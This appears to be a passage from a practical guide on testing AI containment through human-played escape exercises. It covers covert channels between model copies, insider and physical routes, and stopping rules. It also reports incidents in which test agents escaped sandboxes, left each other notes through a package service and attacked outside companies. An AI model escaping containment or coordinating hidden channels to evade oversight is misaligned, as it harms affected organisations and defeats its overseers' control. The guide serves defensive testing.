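In a covert channel test, the receiver can be a second player in another isolated environment or the referee's assistant watching from outside. The choice depends on what might receive a real model's signals. If several copies of the model will run on the same hardware, another copy is the obvious candidate. If only one copy will run and no outside program shares anything with it, there may be no receiver.

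The two players' briefing can affect the result more than their skill does. Standard capacity estimates assume that the sender and receiver have privately agreed on a mechanism and a code, which is the right assumption for estimating the most information that could pass. Without an agreement, both players have to think of the same mechanism. If there are 20 plausible mechanisms and each player picks one at random, they match on the first attempt 5 per cent of the time. If they have similar habits, so that each independently picks the same favourite with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from the other 19, they match on the first attempt 49 per cent of the time. Two strangers may be like the random pair, while copies of one model may be like the pair with similar habits, so a failure by two people who were not allowed to confer is weak evidence that copies would fail too.

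The uncoordinated test should come first, as with blind and informed stages, and the players can meet afterwards. If they manage to communicate only after meeting, the host learns that the mechanism works and that the obstacle was finding a partner. That obstacle could disappear if the model's training gives all its copies the same conventions.

When there are more than two participants, they can combine their channels. If 50 pairs each have a channel of 0.1 bits per second, their combined capacity is 5 bits per second, enough to send a key in under a minute. The total is lower if the pairs rely on the same mechanism and interfere with one another. A limit on each channel can therefore allow far more than the host intended, so the rules should specify whether the limit covers one channel or all of them.

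The host should also consider where the receiver is. The 1993 guide says that capacities of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable in a system that handles only secret and top secret material and cannot leak anything to a level below secret. Similarly, a channel with fairly high capacity between two contained models may be acceptable if neither can reach the outside and the host does not rely on them being independent.

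### Three rules a host can adopt

The strictest rule requires a demonstration. The referee draws a random string on the day, gives it to the player inside, and counts the channel only if the receiver reproduces it. A receiver who is guessing gets 20 random bits right about once in a million attempts. Even a noisy result can be convincing, since a guesser gets 75 or more bits out of 100 right less than once in a million attempts. The time the transmission takes also gives a minimum for the channel's capacity. The main drawback is the time the player needs. If finding a mechanism takes five days and making it reliable takes another 15, an exercise of one or two weeks will record nothing, so the typical error under this rule is to treat an unfinished channel as harmless.

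Under a more generous rule, the host accepts a measured capacity, and the player only has to show that actions at one end produce a detectable change at the other. The referee then measures how often this can happen, calculates the capacity, and issues a white card for any message the channel could carry in the time the real model will have. In the same example, the player needs five days instead of 20. The drawback for the host is that the measurement must be careful and repeatable, and may need a nearly idle system. This rule tends to exaggerate the danger because the usual calculation ignores noise and the time the two ends need to coordinate. It can also understate the danger if the player has found a slow version of something that a better expert could do faster.

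The third option is to keep covert channels out of the exercise and commission a separate laboratory analysis. Specialists list everything the contained system shares with anything else, estimate the capacity of each possible channel, and give the referee a figure to use in play. This option is the most thorough and usually the most expensive, since it may take weeks and require source code and hardware documentation the host does not own. The typical error is to test a laboratory system that differs from the real one. According to the National Computer Security Center, the same measurement can give different results on two machines that differ only in memory size. NIST's optional remedy, given in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, is to measure a selection of channels in the environment where the system actually operates.

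A laboratory may also copy an assumption from the 1993 guide that does not suit containment. The guide leaves out channels that only administrators can use, because an organisation has to trust its administrators anyway and they have easier ways to leak information. But an exercise with a late start may give the player administrator rights on one machine because the host is not confident that the model will never gain them. The specialists need to know about such a start before they decide which channels to ignore.

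Measured capacity is probably the best default for an exercise of a few days. It lets an ordinary player report a promising lead without becoming a specialist, and when it is wrong, it usually makes the host too cautious rather than too confident. The host can reserve full demonstrations for when the measured rate is close to the allowed limit or an expensive repair depends on the answer. A laboratory analysis is worth the money when the containment protects secrets that the host cannot replace quickly, or when many copies of a model will share hardware for months. A host that can afford none of these should write "covert channels not tested" beside its result and shorten the life of its keys, which makes slow channels less useful.

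## Physical routes and property the host does not own

Information can leave through a covert channel in shared hardware, but it can also leave when somebody carries the hardware out of the building. An AI system has no body, so it can cause such a physical act only through people or machines that act on what it writes. The host has to decide which physical acts to include in the exercise. The host also has to find out who owns whatever the player might touch, because it can authorise attacks only on its own property.

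### Which physical acts to include

A workable test is whether the model could cause the act through a channel it has. Suppose the imagined company's player tells the operator that a disk is failing. The operator orders a replacement, and a technician takes the old disk, with its contents, to a supplier. The model could have sent the same message, so the act belongs in the exercise. The theft of the whole computer by a burglar is a problem for site security, but it falls outside the exercise because no message from the model caused it.

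| Act | Channel the system needs | How to play it |
|---|---|---|
| A technician swaps a part on request | Messages to the operator, or fault reports that create a job | The referee's assistant plays the technician and follows the real work instructions |
| An employee agrees to help | Contact with that employee, and something to offer or threaten | A white card, or a trial with someone who has consented |
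| A robot moves something or a door unlocks | Commands to the machine or to the software that schedules it | The player gets the same commands on a spare machine or a simulator |
| A visitor plugs in a phone by mistake | Access to the machine the phone is plugged into | The referee connects a test device |
| A burglar steals the computer | None | Leave it out |

The visitor's phone fails the test as worded because the system did not cause the mistake, but it should count anyway because the system could take advantage of it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone connects a stray device. The chance of this happening at least once is about 22 per cent over a year of running the model, but 0.2 per cent over three days of play. The referee should therefore stage the accident rather than wait for it, and allow for its rarity afterwards.

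An employee might act without any prompting because they want to sell the model or believe it deserves to be free. The system did not cause this either, so it is not one of the player's moves, but the host can study it by starting the player partway through the scenario with that employee's access.

A published list can help the host notice physical routes it has forgotten. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) lists 38 ways of stealing a model's parameters, including physical access, attacks through suppliers, and bribery or blackmail of staff. The list was written about human thieves, so the host should check whether the contained model could use each method. Most contained models could not carry out an armed break-in, but a model that can move money or make a believable promise could try to bribe staff.

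The RAND list also predates the incidents of 2026, in which agents reached outside companies through a shared software service. Australian government guidance of 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, starts instead with how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. A host could use the RAND list to find targets and the Australian guidance to find ways of reaching them.

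### How nuclear force-on-force drills work

The best-documented exercises against physical attack take place at US nuclear power plants. In a force-on-force drill, a mock attack team tries to reach safety equipment and guards try to stop it. The drills simulate an armed break-in rather than an AI's escape, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has run them since 1991, has had to decide how strong an attacker to assume and how much inside help to allow.

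Plants have to withstand only the "design basis threat", not every conceivable attack. The regulation, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, can identify the equipment they need to reach, and may come as one group or several. The threat also includes vehicle bombs, on land and water, and a cyber attack.

The attackers may have help from a knowledgeable insider. A passive insider provides information, while an active one helps in ways such as opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the attack. In an escape exercise, giving the player the design documents is like assuming a passive insider, and giving the player a white card for a cooperative operator is like assuming an active one.

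In the 1990s the NRC assumed a weaker threat of three attackers with one passive insider, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, says that when the commissioners revised the threat after the attacks of September 2001, they added that background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations could make an active insider less likely. A host that vets its operators might make the same argument, but vetting is weak protection against an honest operator who believes a false fault report.

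Before a drill, inspectors walk round the site, study its security plan and try out attacks on a mock-up. With advisers from US Special Operations Command, they then write scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses. NRC (2013) described the attack plan as a closely guarded secret known only to the mock attackers and the inspection team. The attackers therefore carry out a plan that others have designed, whereas a player in an escape exercise normally has to devise the plan as well. A host that borrows the nuclear format would learn whether its defences stop a few chosen routes, but would learn nothing about routes its planners missed.

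Several rules protect people and the plant. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the normal guards keep protecting the site while a second guard force takes part in the exercise, and that both sides simulate weapons and explosives with electronic equipment and other means. The NRC stopped the drills after September 2001 because they would have distracted guards who were already on the highest alert, and resumed them in February 2003.

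Controllers in NRC security exercises do much of what a referee does in an escape exercise. A GAO follow-up records that the NRC issued a guideline on controllers' responsibilities in 2006, after GAO advised it to look for artificial features it could reduce. Inspectors can call the result "indeterminate" if controllers make serious mistakes or if guards win by using practices that the site's strategy did not anticipate. A host should be as strict with itself and give the containment no credit if the player fails only because a technician happened to unplug a machine.

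### How often plants fail

By law, each plant has an exercise at least every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. They included 33 completed exercises, of which the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers simulate destroying some, but not all, of the equipment in a target set. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

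The record used to be much worse. Lyman, a longtime critic of the NRC who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviews the history in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 of them (47 per cent) had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand.

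Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. The NRC reports eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with none in 2020 or 2024. If each happened in a different inspection, and the NRC held about 18 inspections a year, about 6 per cent of inspections included one, which is near the bottom of Lyman's range.

Lyman agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s, but a failure rate alone cannot show how much of the change is due to better guards and how much to different drills. Similarly, a host whose players escape less often each year cannot tell whether its security improved or the exercise changed, unless it keeps some part of the exercise the same.

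### Artificial features of the drills

| Feature of the drill | Side it helps | Equivalent in an escape exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The plant knows the date in advance | Defenders | Monitoring staff know when play starts |
| The defined threat omits some weapons | Defenders | The rules exclude some channels |
| Guards learn about the scenario | Defenders | Monitoring staff see the player's plan |
| Planners study the site and aim at its weaknesses | Attackers | The player receives the design |
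| The attackers may have inside help | Attackers | The referee grants help from staff |
| Both sides simulate weapons and explosives | Either | The referee rules on steps that nobody carries out |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* puts the advance notice of force-on-force inspections at about six weeks and notes that it reduces surprise. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the notice is for safety and logistics, including the need to staff two guard forces. An escape exercise seldom needs a second guard force, so the host can tell one duty manager and keep the date from everyone else who watches the alarms.

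GAO watched three inspections and found that in one, a lapse in protecting the scenario may have given the guards knowledge that improved their performance. To prevent a similar lapse in an escape exercise, the player should keep notes and messages to the referee off any system that the monitoring staff can read.

The defined threat can be made easier to defend against for reasons unrelated to attackers. GAO reports that NRC staff used detailed intelligence to recommend including two weapons, which the commissioners then removed. The commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, or for whether cost should matter. A host should record why it removed each tactic from its exercise, because the model can still use a tactic that was removed on grounds of cost.

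### When the owner runs the drill

The NRC is now giving plant owners more control. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), its staff announced a new scoring method that would limit how many features of the defined threat one scenario can combine. Industry representatives are developing the method, and the staff will evaluate it before use. The staff also plan to change how they test tactics that are impractical to simulate and may create unfair opportunities.

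In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a larger role for owners in writing scenarios. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* says the proposal would let an owner draft the scenario, the narrative of the attack and the controllers' instructions, subject to the NRC's approval. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the owner will conduct the drill and the NRC will only observe it, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

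In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, an acting office director at the NRC, defends the larger role for owners. He argues that the scenarios will be more realistic because owners know their plants better than the agency does, and says the NRC will still choose the target. Lyman sees a conflict of interest. He says the industry's plan to run its own drills, proposed before September 2001, offered too many ways to tilt them in the guards' favour.

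According to an inquiry by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general, the public and members of Congress questioned the agency's drills over a conflict of interest, because Wackenhut, the company that conducted the mock attacks, also guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. The agency now requires a clear separation between mock attackers and plant guards.

The host of an escape exercise has a conflict of interest because it hires the player and writes the rules. Groom is right that the owner's knowledge is valuable, but the host can share that knowledge without choosing the attack. An outsider should pick the starting position and the escape condition from the host's list of claims, and the company that built the containment should not supply the player or the referee.

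Groom also welcomes the end of labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", because they encourage both sides to treat a drill as a contest. Dropping them may help guards learn, but a host deciding whether to run a dangerous model still needs to know whether the player got out.

### Why permission has to come from the right owner

On 11 September 2019, sheriff's officers in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn for entering the county courthouse after hours. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to test its security.

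The best account of what went wrong is the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a summary of a hearing held three weeks later. The courthouse contained county offices unrelated to the courts, and the sheriff was responsible for its security. Nobody had told the county about the test. The Judicial Branch had told Coalfire in 2015 that it did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this for the 2019 contract.

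The Judicial Branch and the testers also understood the contract differently. The contract allowed lock-picking, but the branch expected the testers to pick locks only to reach secure areas under its own control. Tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed the branch's approval, and the branch knew of no request. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and the branch's staff had not given it a legal review. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the branch as saying it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that their work was authorised and that the physical tests covered five locations.

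A Judicial Branch employee phoned the sheriff and asked him to release the two men, but they still went to jail and were charged with burglary and possessing burglary tools. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) reports that the charges were dropped about four months later. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle a lawsuit for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*.

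Officials told the hearing that officers who respond to an alarm without knowing about a test assume a crime may be in progress, so somebody could get hurt. The owner's permission does not remove this danger unless the people who answer the alarm can quickly confirm that the test is authorized.

An escape exercise rarely involves a physical break-in, but the host may own less of the property involved than it thinks. The details depend on contracts and local law, so the host should have a lawyer check its version of this table.

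| Property | What the host can usually authorise | What needs someone else's permission |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own building and machines | Lawful attacks that do not endanger people | Deception of staff who work for a contractor |
| A rented data centre | Attacks on its own machines | Attacks on the landlord's locks, guards, power supply and shared network |
| A cloud service | Attacks on its own accounts and virtual machines, within the provider's terms | Attacks on the provider's physical machines and management systems |
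| Purchased software | Attacks on its installed copy, if the licence allows them | Attacks on the supplier's servers or update system |
| Other organisations' websites and accounts | Nothing | Everything |

A landlord or cloud provider may be unable to agree to a test that puts its other customers at risk, even on a system it owns. If the player's route reaches such a system, the player should stop and describe the next step. The referee can then move the attack to a replica or issue a white card.

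A working password does not count as permission either, so the imagined company's player was right to ask before using the one that opened a supplier's system.

### Model tests that reached outside organisations

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test in sandboxes meant to have no direct internet access. The sandboxes could get software packages through an internal service that ran a product from the company JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through previously unknown flaws in this service. They then used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold material relevant to their test.

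OpenAI had two months of warnings. In May, agents were already using the package service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over the service with administrator rights. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw.

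Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure. They also used a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and an application hosted on the cloud service Modal. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. SC Media counts four affected accounts on four outside services.

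Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, 12 days after its agents had reached the internet, OpenAI worked out that they were probably responsible. The two companies made the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, published the news on 21 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

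The other incidents happened because Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, ran a supposedly isolated environment that could reach the public internet. According to the commentary in SC Media, the invented name of a target happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it.

Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three cases in which models in outside companies' test environments had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until someone told them. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate does not measure how dangerous the faulty environment was, because many of the runs may never have used it. Irregular later said that its customers'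 disclosures all traced back to the same problem in one test scenario.

A human player who is told that every reachable system belongs to the exercise could attack a real company in the same way. The player might notice a genuine customer page and stop, but the host should not depend on that. The company would never have agreed to the rules, so the player would be in much the same position as the testers in Iowa.

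### Checks to make before play

The fault at Irregular is easier to check for. Someone who did not build the environment should try to contact a server the host owns on the public internet from every machine the player can use, then check on the server whether anything arrived. Reading the configuration is not enough, since it may describe only what the builders intended. The check should take place on the morning of play and again after every change.

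This check would probably not have caught the flaws at OpenAI, because nobody knew about them and ordinary escape attempts failed. The host therefore needs another barrier that still works if the package service fails completely, and an alarm on unexpected outgoing traffic. After the incident, OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from the package service. For a short exercise with a human player, the host could instead copy the approved packages into the environment beforehand and disconnect the service that fetches new ones.

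Invented domain names need checking too. If each name has a 1 per cent chance of matching a real domain, a scenario with 50 names has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one match. Searching for each name helps, but somebody could register it the following week. Endings such as .test and .example are safer because internet standards reserve them so that they never lead to a real site. The player may find them slightly artificial, but that matters less than the risk of attacking a stranger's site.

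A replica lets the player attack a supplier's product without touching the supplier's own systems. The host installs its own copy, fills it with invented customers and data, and replaces any real password with one that works only on the replica. The new password should go where the real one was, so that the player still has to find it. A copy can lack mistakes that exist in the real system, so the host should ask the supplier to check the replica's settings.

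A flaw in a replica is probably also present in the real product, which puts the supplier's other customers at risk. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to JFrog and worked with the company to fix them. The host, player and supplier should agree beforehand on who will report a flaw and how long the player must keep it secret.

The referee should also confirm that the player can complete the assigned task without leaving the permitted systems. At OpenAI, the activity in May began after an agent received a task that required files it could not reach, and the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute also followed mistakes in the task instructions. If a player's instructions mention a missing document, the player should be able to get it from the referee.

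Australia's guidance recommends using short-lived credentials that the operators can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The rehearsal should include phoning every outside organisation that the exercise could affect, at the times of day when the exercise will run. Whoever answers needs to know what the exercise is and whom to call back.

If the host rents its test environment, the contract should cover faults discovered later. SC Media recommends a dated record of each run with the environment's version, the network access it actually had and the list of targets. Without this record, a host that learns in November about an open connection may be unable to tell whether its July exercise used the same setup. The testing company should also have to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty setup, even if it found the fault during someone else's test.

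## How long to run and when to stop

Permission to attack always has an end date, which most hosts probably choose to fit their budget. That date also determines which escape routes the player has a realistic chance of finding.

### A model of discovery time

Suppose that a player who has not yet found a certain route has the same chance of finding it in every hour of play. The probability that the player finds it by time t is then

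P(found by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ),

where τ (tau) is the route's mean discovery time, the average number of hours players would need if nobody stopped them. Engineers use the same formula for the time until a component fails. The table applies it to three routes.

| Length of play | τ = 8 hours | τ = 40 hours | τ = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (three working days) | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 99% | 63% | 10% |
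| 120 hours (three working weeks) | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 720 hours (30 days around the clock) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 83% |

A week is more than enough time to find the easy route but gives little chance of finding the hard one. A 95 per cent chance of finding a route requires play to last about three times τ, or 30 working weeks for the 400-hour route.

The bottom row matters because a model can run day and night for a month. A model exactly as skilled and fast as the player would find the 400-hour route in about five out of six such runs, but the host would learn of that route from only one in ten one-week exercises.

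A host can also use the formula when a player finds no escape route. In 40 hours, a player has only a 5 per cent chance of missing a route with a τ of 13 hours, so the host can be fairly confident that this player had no route that easy. The player has a 37 per cent chance of missing one with a τ of 40 hours, but would almost certainly find it in a month-long run.

Suppose all three routes exist and play stops at the first escape. Each route's chance of coming first is proportional to 1/τ, so the 8-hour route ends play in about 82 per cent of exercises, the 40-hour route in 16 per cent and the 400-hour route in 1.6 per cent. The host then repairs the route that was used, which is usually the easiest, and the other two stay open.

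### Where the model fails

A player is rarely as likely to find an escape route in the first hour as in the thirtieth. If a route takes an average of 40 hours of searching to find, a player who can search from the start has a 63 per cent chance of finding it in a 40-hour exercise. That falls to 45 per cent if the player must first spend 16 hours learning the environment. A player who isn't told the design and needs 60 hours to discover it has no chance.

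Many routes also consist of steps the player has to complete in order. If a route has three steps, each with a mean time of 20 hours, treating it as a single discovery with a τ of 60 hours would give the player a 15 per cent chance of escaping within ten hours. The real chance is 1.4 per cent, because the player would have to finish all three steps much faster than average.

The table also treats the three searches as independent, but a person can follow only one lead at a time, so time spent on one route leaves less for the others. Sometimes, though, a password or tool from an abandoned attempt makes another route quicker.

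Ignoring differences between players is probably the most expensive mistake. Suppose half of all suitable players would find a route with a τ of 10 hours, and the other half would never think of it. If a player finds nothing in a 40-hour week, the chance that they are in the half who could find it is below 2 per cent. A second week with the same player would therefore have about a 2 per cent chance of finding the route, compared with about 49 per cent for a week with somebody new. A host with money for two weeks should usually hire two people.

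### Students attacking a university network

Some of the best evidence on how people's success changes over time comes from security experiments in the 1990s at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Students tried to gain more access to a computer system rather than escape from one.

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot. The target was 22 workstations with a shared file server. Other people kept using these machines throughout. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts, so they began inside the system with limited rights, much as a contained model would.

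The researchers wanted a measure of security like the mean time to failure in reliability engineering. They proposed measuring effort, which combines working time with the attacker's skill and other resources. They rejected calendar time because hours when nobody is attacking a system don't show how well it resists. Automation also makes effort harder to measure. The logs recorded more than 73,000 commands and programs run by the attackers, most of them started automatically by software. A host that writes "40 hours" into its rules should therefore specify whether a script left running overnight counts.

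At first the students had no deadline. The researchers feared that students who knew when the exercise would end would change what they tried, so they planned to stop when the students lost interest. Of the 22 people at the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report, and almost half of all the reports arrived in the first days. By early March activity was so low that the experimenter announced an end date three weeks ahead, chosen to avoid the students' exams. The pilot ran for seven weeks and produced 25 reports of breaches.

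Four years later, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Success is unlikely in the learning phase, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breach to luck. The standard attack phase is much more productive, but the chance of success is small again in the innovative attack phase. The pilot illustrates the standard and innovative labels. About two thirds of its attacks used methods the students seem to have known already, and the rest were more original.

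During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as the simple model predicts. Jonsson and Olovsson call their three phases a hypothesis, and the data support a constant hourly chance of a breach only in the standard phase, which is the middle one. This is a problem for a host, because a well-maintained containment should already resist every standard method. A player who spends a week trying those methods without success may stop just as the relevant part of the search begins. In the interview after play, the referee should ask how many hours the player spent on known methods and how many on new ideas.

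### The Zero Energy results

A test of AI models that the UK's AISI published in December 2026 shows how fast an automated search can now be. The test used Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that a US security company helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Nobody planted a route for the models to find. They started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

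| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

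The fastest of the 12 runs took 5.3 hours, which is weak evidence against the simple model. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same chance of success in every hour, with a median of 15.4 hours, the fastest run would take that long or longer only about 6 per cent of the time. A sequence of steps that nobody can rush would explain the lack of earlier successes, although 12 runs are too few to be sure.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also accidentally started inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud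 services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, saying the results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team."

The figures may understate what the models can do. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

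### Budgets set in human days

Zero Energy was a test of getting deeper into a network with the internet switched off, so its run times do not apply directly to an escape exercise. They still show how a time limit can hide success. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so at least six took longer than 40 hours. Those runs would have counted as failures under a limit of one 40-hour working week. AISI similarly concluded that raising the limit on the computing power AI agents may use in tests changes both their measured capability and how fast capability seems to improve.

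Counting in working days also hides how much a model can do while people are away. If GPT-6.2 Astra had started at six, when the imagined company's player went home, a median run would have ended before 9:30 the next morning.

The time budget for the exercise should be based on how the model will be used. Ten copies running around the clock for a week have 1,680 hours in total. A player with 40 hours covers 2.4 per cent of that, even if an hour of a person's work achieves as much as an hour of the model's. The practical response is to treat the exercise as a sample and to reduce the time the model has.

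Short runs with a fresh start protect much better against some routes than others. Under the simple model, an AI is exactly as likely to find the 400-hour route in 30 separate runs of 24 hours as in one run of 720 hours, because earlier failures don't change its chance of success in the next hour. But if a route has three steps that take 200 hours each on average, an AI that runs for 720 hours without a break completes it 70 per cent of the time. If the host resets everything each day and the AI carries nothing over, the chance that it completes the route in any of the 30 runs is below 1 per cent. A host that plans to rely on daily resets should give the player the same resets, and check during play that nothing survives them.

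Cost supports the same conclusion. If a player charges $1,000 a day, a week costs as much as about 30 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Most hosts can't buy those runs today, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Haigh expects openly available models with comparable hacking skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If he is right, many hosts will be able to run a long automated search before they hire a player.

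A clean record can become outdated as models improve. A host that had tested Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, would have seen no successes, but later models succeeded in every completed run. A report should give a date after which the host will no longer rely on it, and say that the host will stop sooner if a much stronger model appears.

### Choosing a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends the search for routes.

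| Stopping rule | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of hours | Comparing exercises and planning staff time | Slow routes stay unfound |
| The first escape | A quick decision on whether to go ahead | Usually reveals only the easiest route |
| Repair each route and continue | Improving the containment | Repairs take time and can introduce faults |
| No new route for a set period | Long searches with several players | Tired players look the same as an empty list of routes |

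A fixed time is the simplest to agree on and report. But knowing the end date can distort play, as the Swedish researchers feared, and defenders know how long they have to hold out, as gatekeepers did in the AI-box games because of the agreed minimum time. The referee can reduce both effects by drawing the last day at random from a range whose exact limits only the referee knows. The player then has to be paid for the longest possible exercise.

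Stopping at the first escape makes sense if any escape would lead the host to cancel the model's run, but it is wasteful if the host intends to repair the fault and go ahead. In the example with three routes, a player who plays the full 40 hours finds the 400-hour route about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent when play ends at the first success.

Repairs can take longer than play, so the clock has to stop while engineers work. A quicker alternative is to forbid the escape route by rule and repair it later. The referee should forbid as little as possible. If two routes share a step and the referee bans that step, the player loses the chance to find the second route, which a hurried repair to another part of the first route would have left open.

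Stopping after a quiet period can mislead badly, even though it sounds like the most scientific rule. Suppose the player has found the 8-hour route but not the other two. A rule that ends play after 16 quiet hours would stop with both still undiscovered 64 per cent of the time. To cut the chance of missing a given route to 5 per cent, the quiet period has to be about three times its τ, which is three working weeks for the 40-hour route. Quiet can also have other causes, as the pilot at Chalmers showed, so only hours the player spent searching should count.

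Tests of AI systems can use more elaborate stopping rules because runs are easy to repeat. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. An exercise with three human players will seldom produce results precise enough to trigger such a rule.

A combination of approaches works well for most hosts. For example, the rules could guarantee 40 hours of play, forbid each route once someone has found it, and add 16 hours whenever someone finds a new route in the last 16, up to 80 hours in total. The parties should write down the rule they choose before play begins, because a host that can stop whenever it likes will be tempted to stop just after a repair, when the containment looks best.

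### Estimating what nobody has found

When several players escape by various routes, how often the routes repeat gives information about routes none of them found. The standard tool for using this information is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It was meant for problems such as estimating how many animals belong to species a naturalist has not yet seen.

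Suppose 20 players work separately, each stops after escaping once, and 12 get out. Five use one route, two use a second, two use a third, and the other three each use a route of their own. The estimated chance that the next escape will use a new route is the number of routes used only once divided by the number of escapes, or 3 ÷ 12 = 25 per cent.

Three of the 12 escapes used a route that no other escape used. Each of those three would have been a surprise if it had come last, so a quarter of the escapes were surprises in this sense.

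The 25 per cent is a share of future escapes, not a count of routes. One fairly easy route that everyone missed or fifty hard ones could account for it. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of routes not yet found. It divides the square of the number of routes seen exactly once by twice the number seen exactly twice, which here gives 9 ÷ 4, or about two more routes. Both figures are very uncertain with so few escapes, and the standard error of the 25 per cent is about 20 percentage points.

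The estimate assumes that each escape is an independent draw from the same set of routes with the same probabilities. People who adapt break this assumption in several ways:

- One player working alone has no reason to use a route twice. If that player finds four routes, all four appear once, and the formula gives a 100 per cent chance that the next will be new, however thorough the search was.
- Players who share notes may all copy the first success. The repeats then make the search look more complete than it was.
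- After a repair, nobody can use the old route again, so later escapes come from a different set of routes.
- A player who hears that the obvious routes are taken will look for unusual ones, which produces more routes with a single user.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one route. In the Swedish pilot, some attackers reported two linked successes as one breach and others reported them as two. Splitting a popular route into variants can turn repeat sightings into single ones, which raises the estimate. Before anyone plays, the referee should decide what makes two routes different, for instance that they need different repairs.

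Because of these problems, the estimate is most useful for the first stage of a large exercise, when players work separately, each stops at their first escape, and the setup stays the same for everyone. Few hosts will have enough players for that, but runs by AI models on identical copies of the setup would fit it well. The estimate does not cover routes that are beyond the skill of everyone who took part.

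### When nobody escapes

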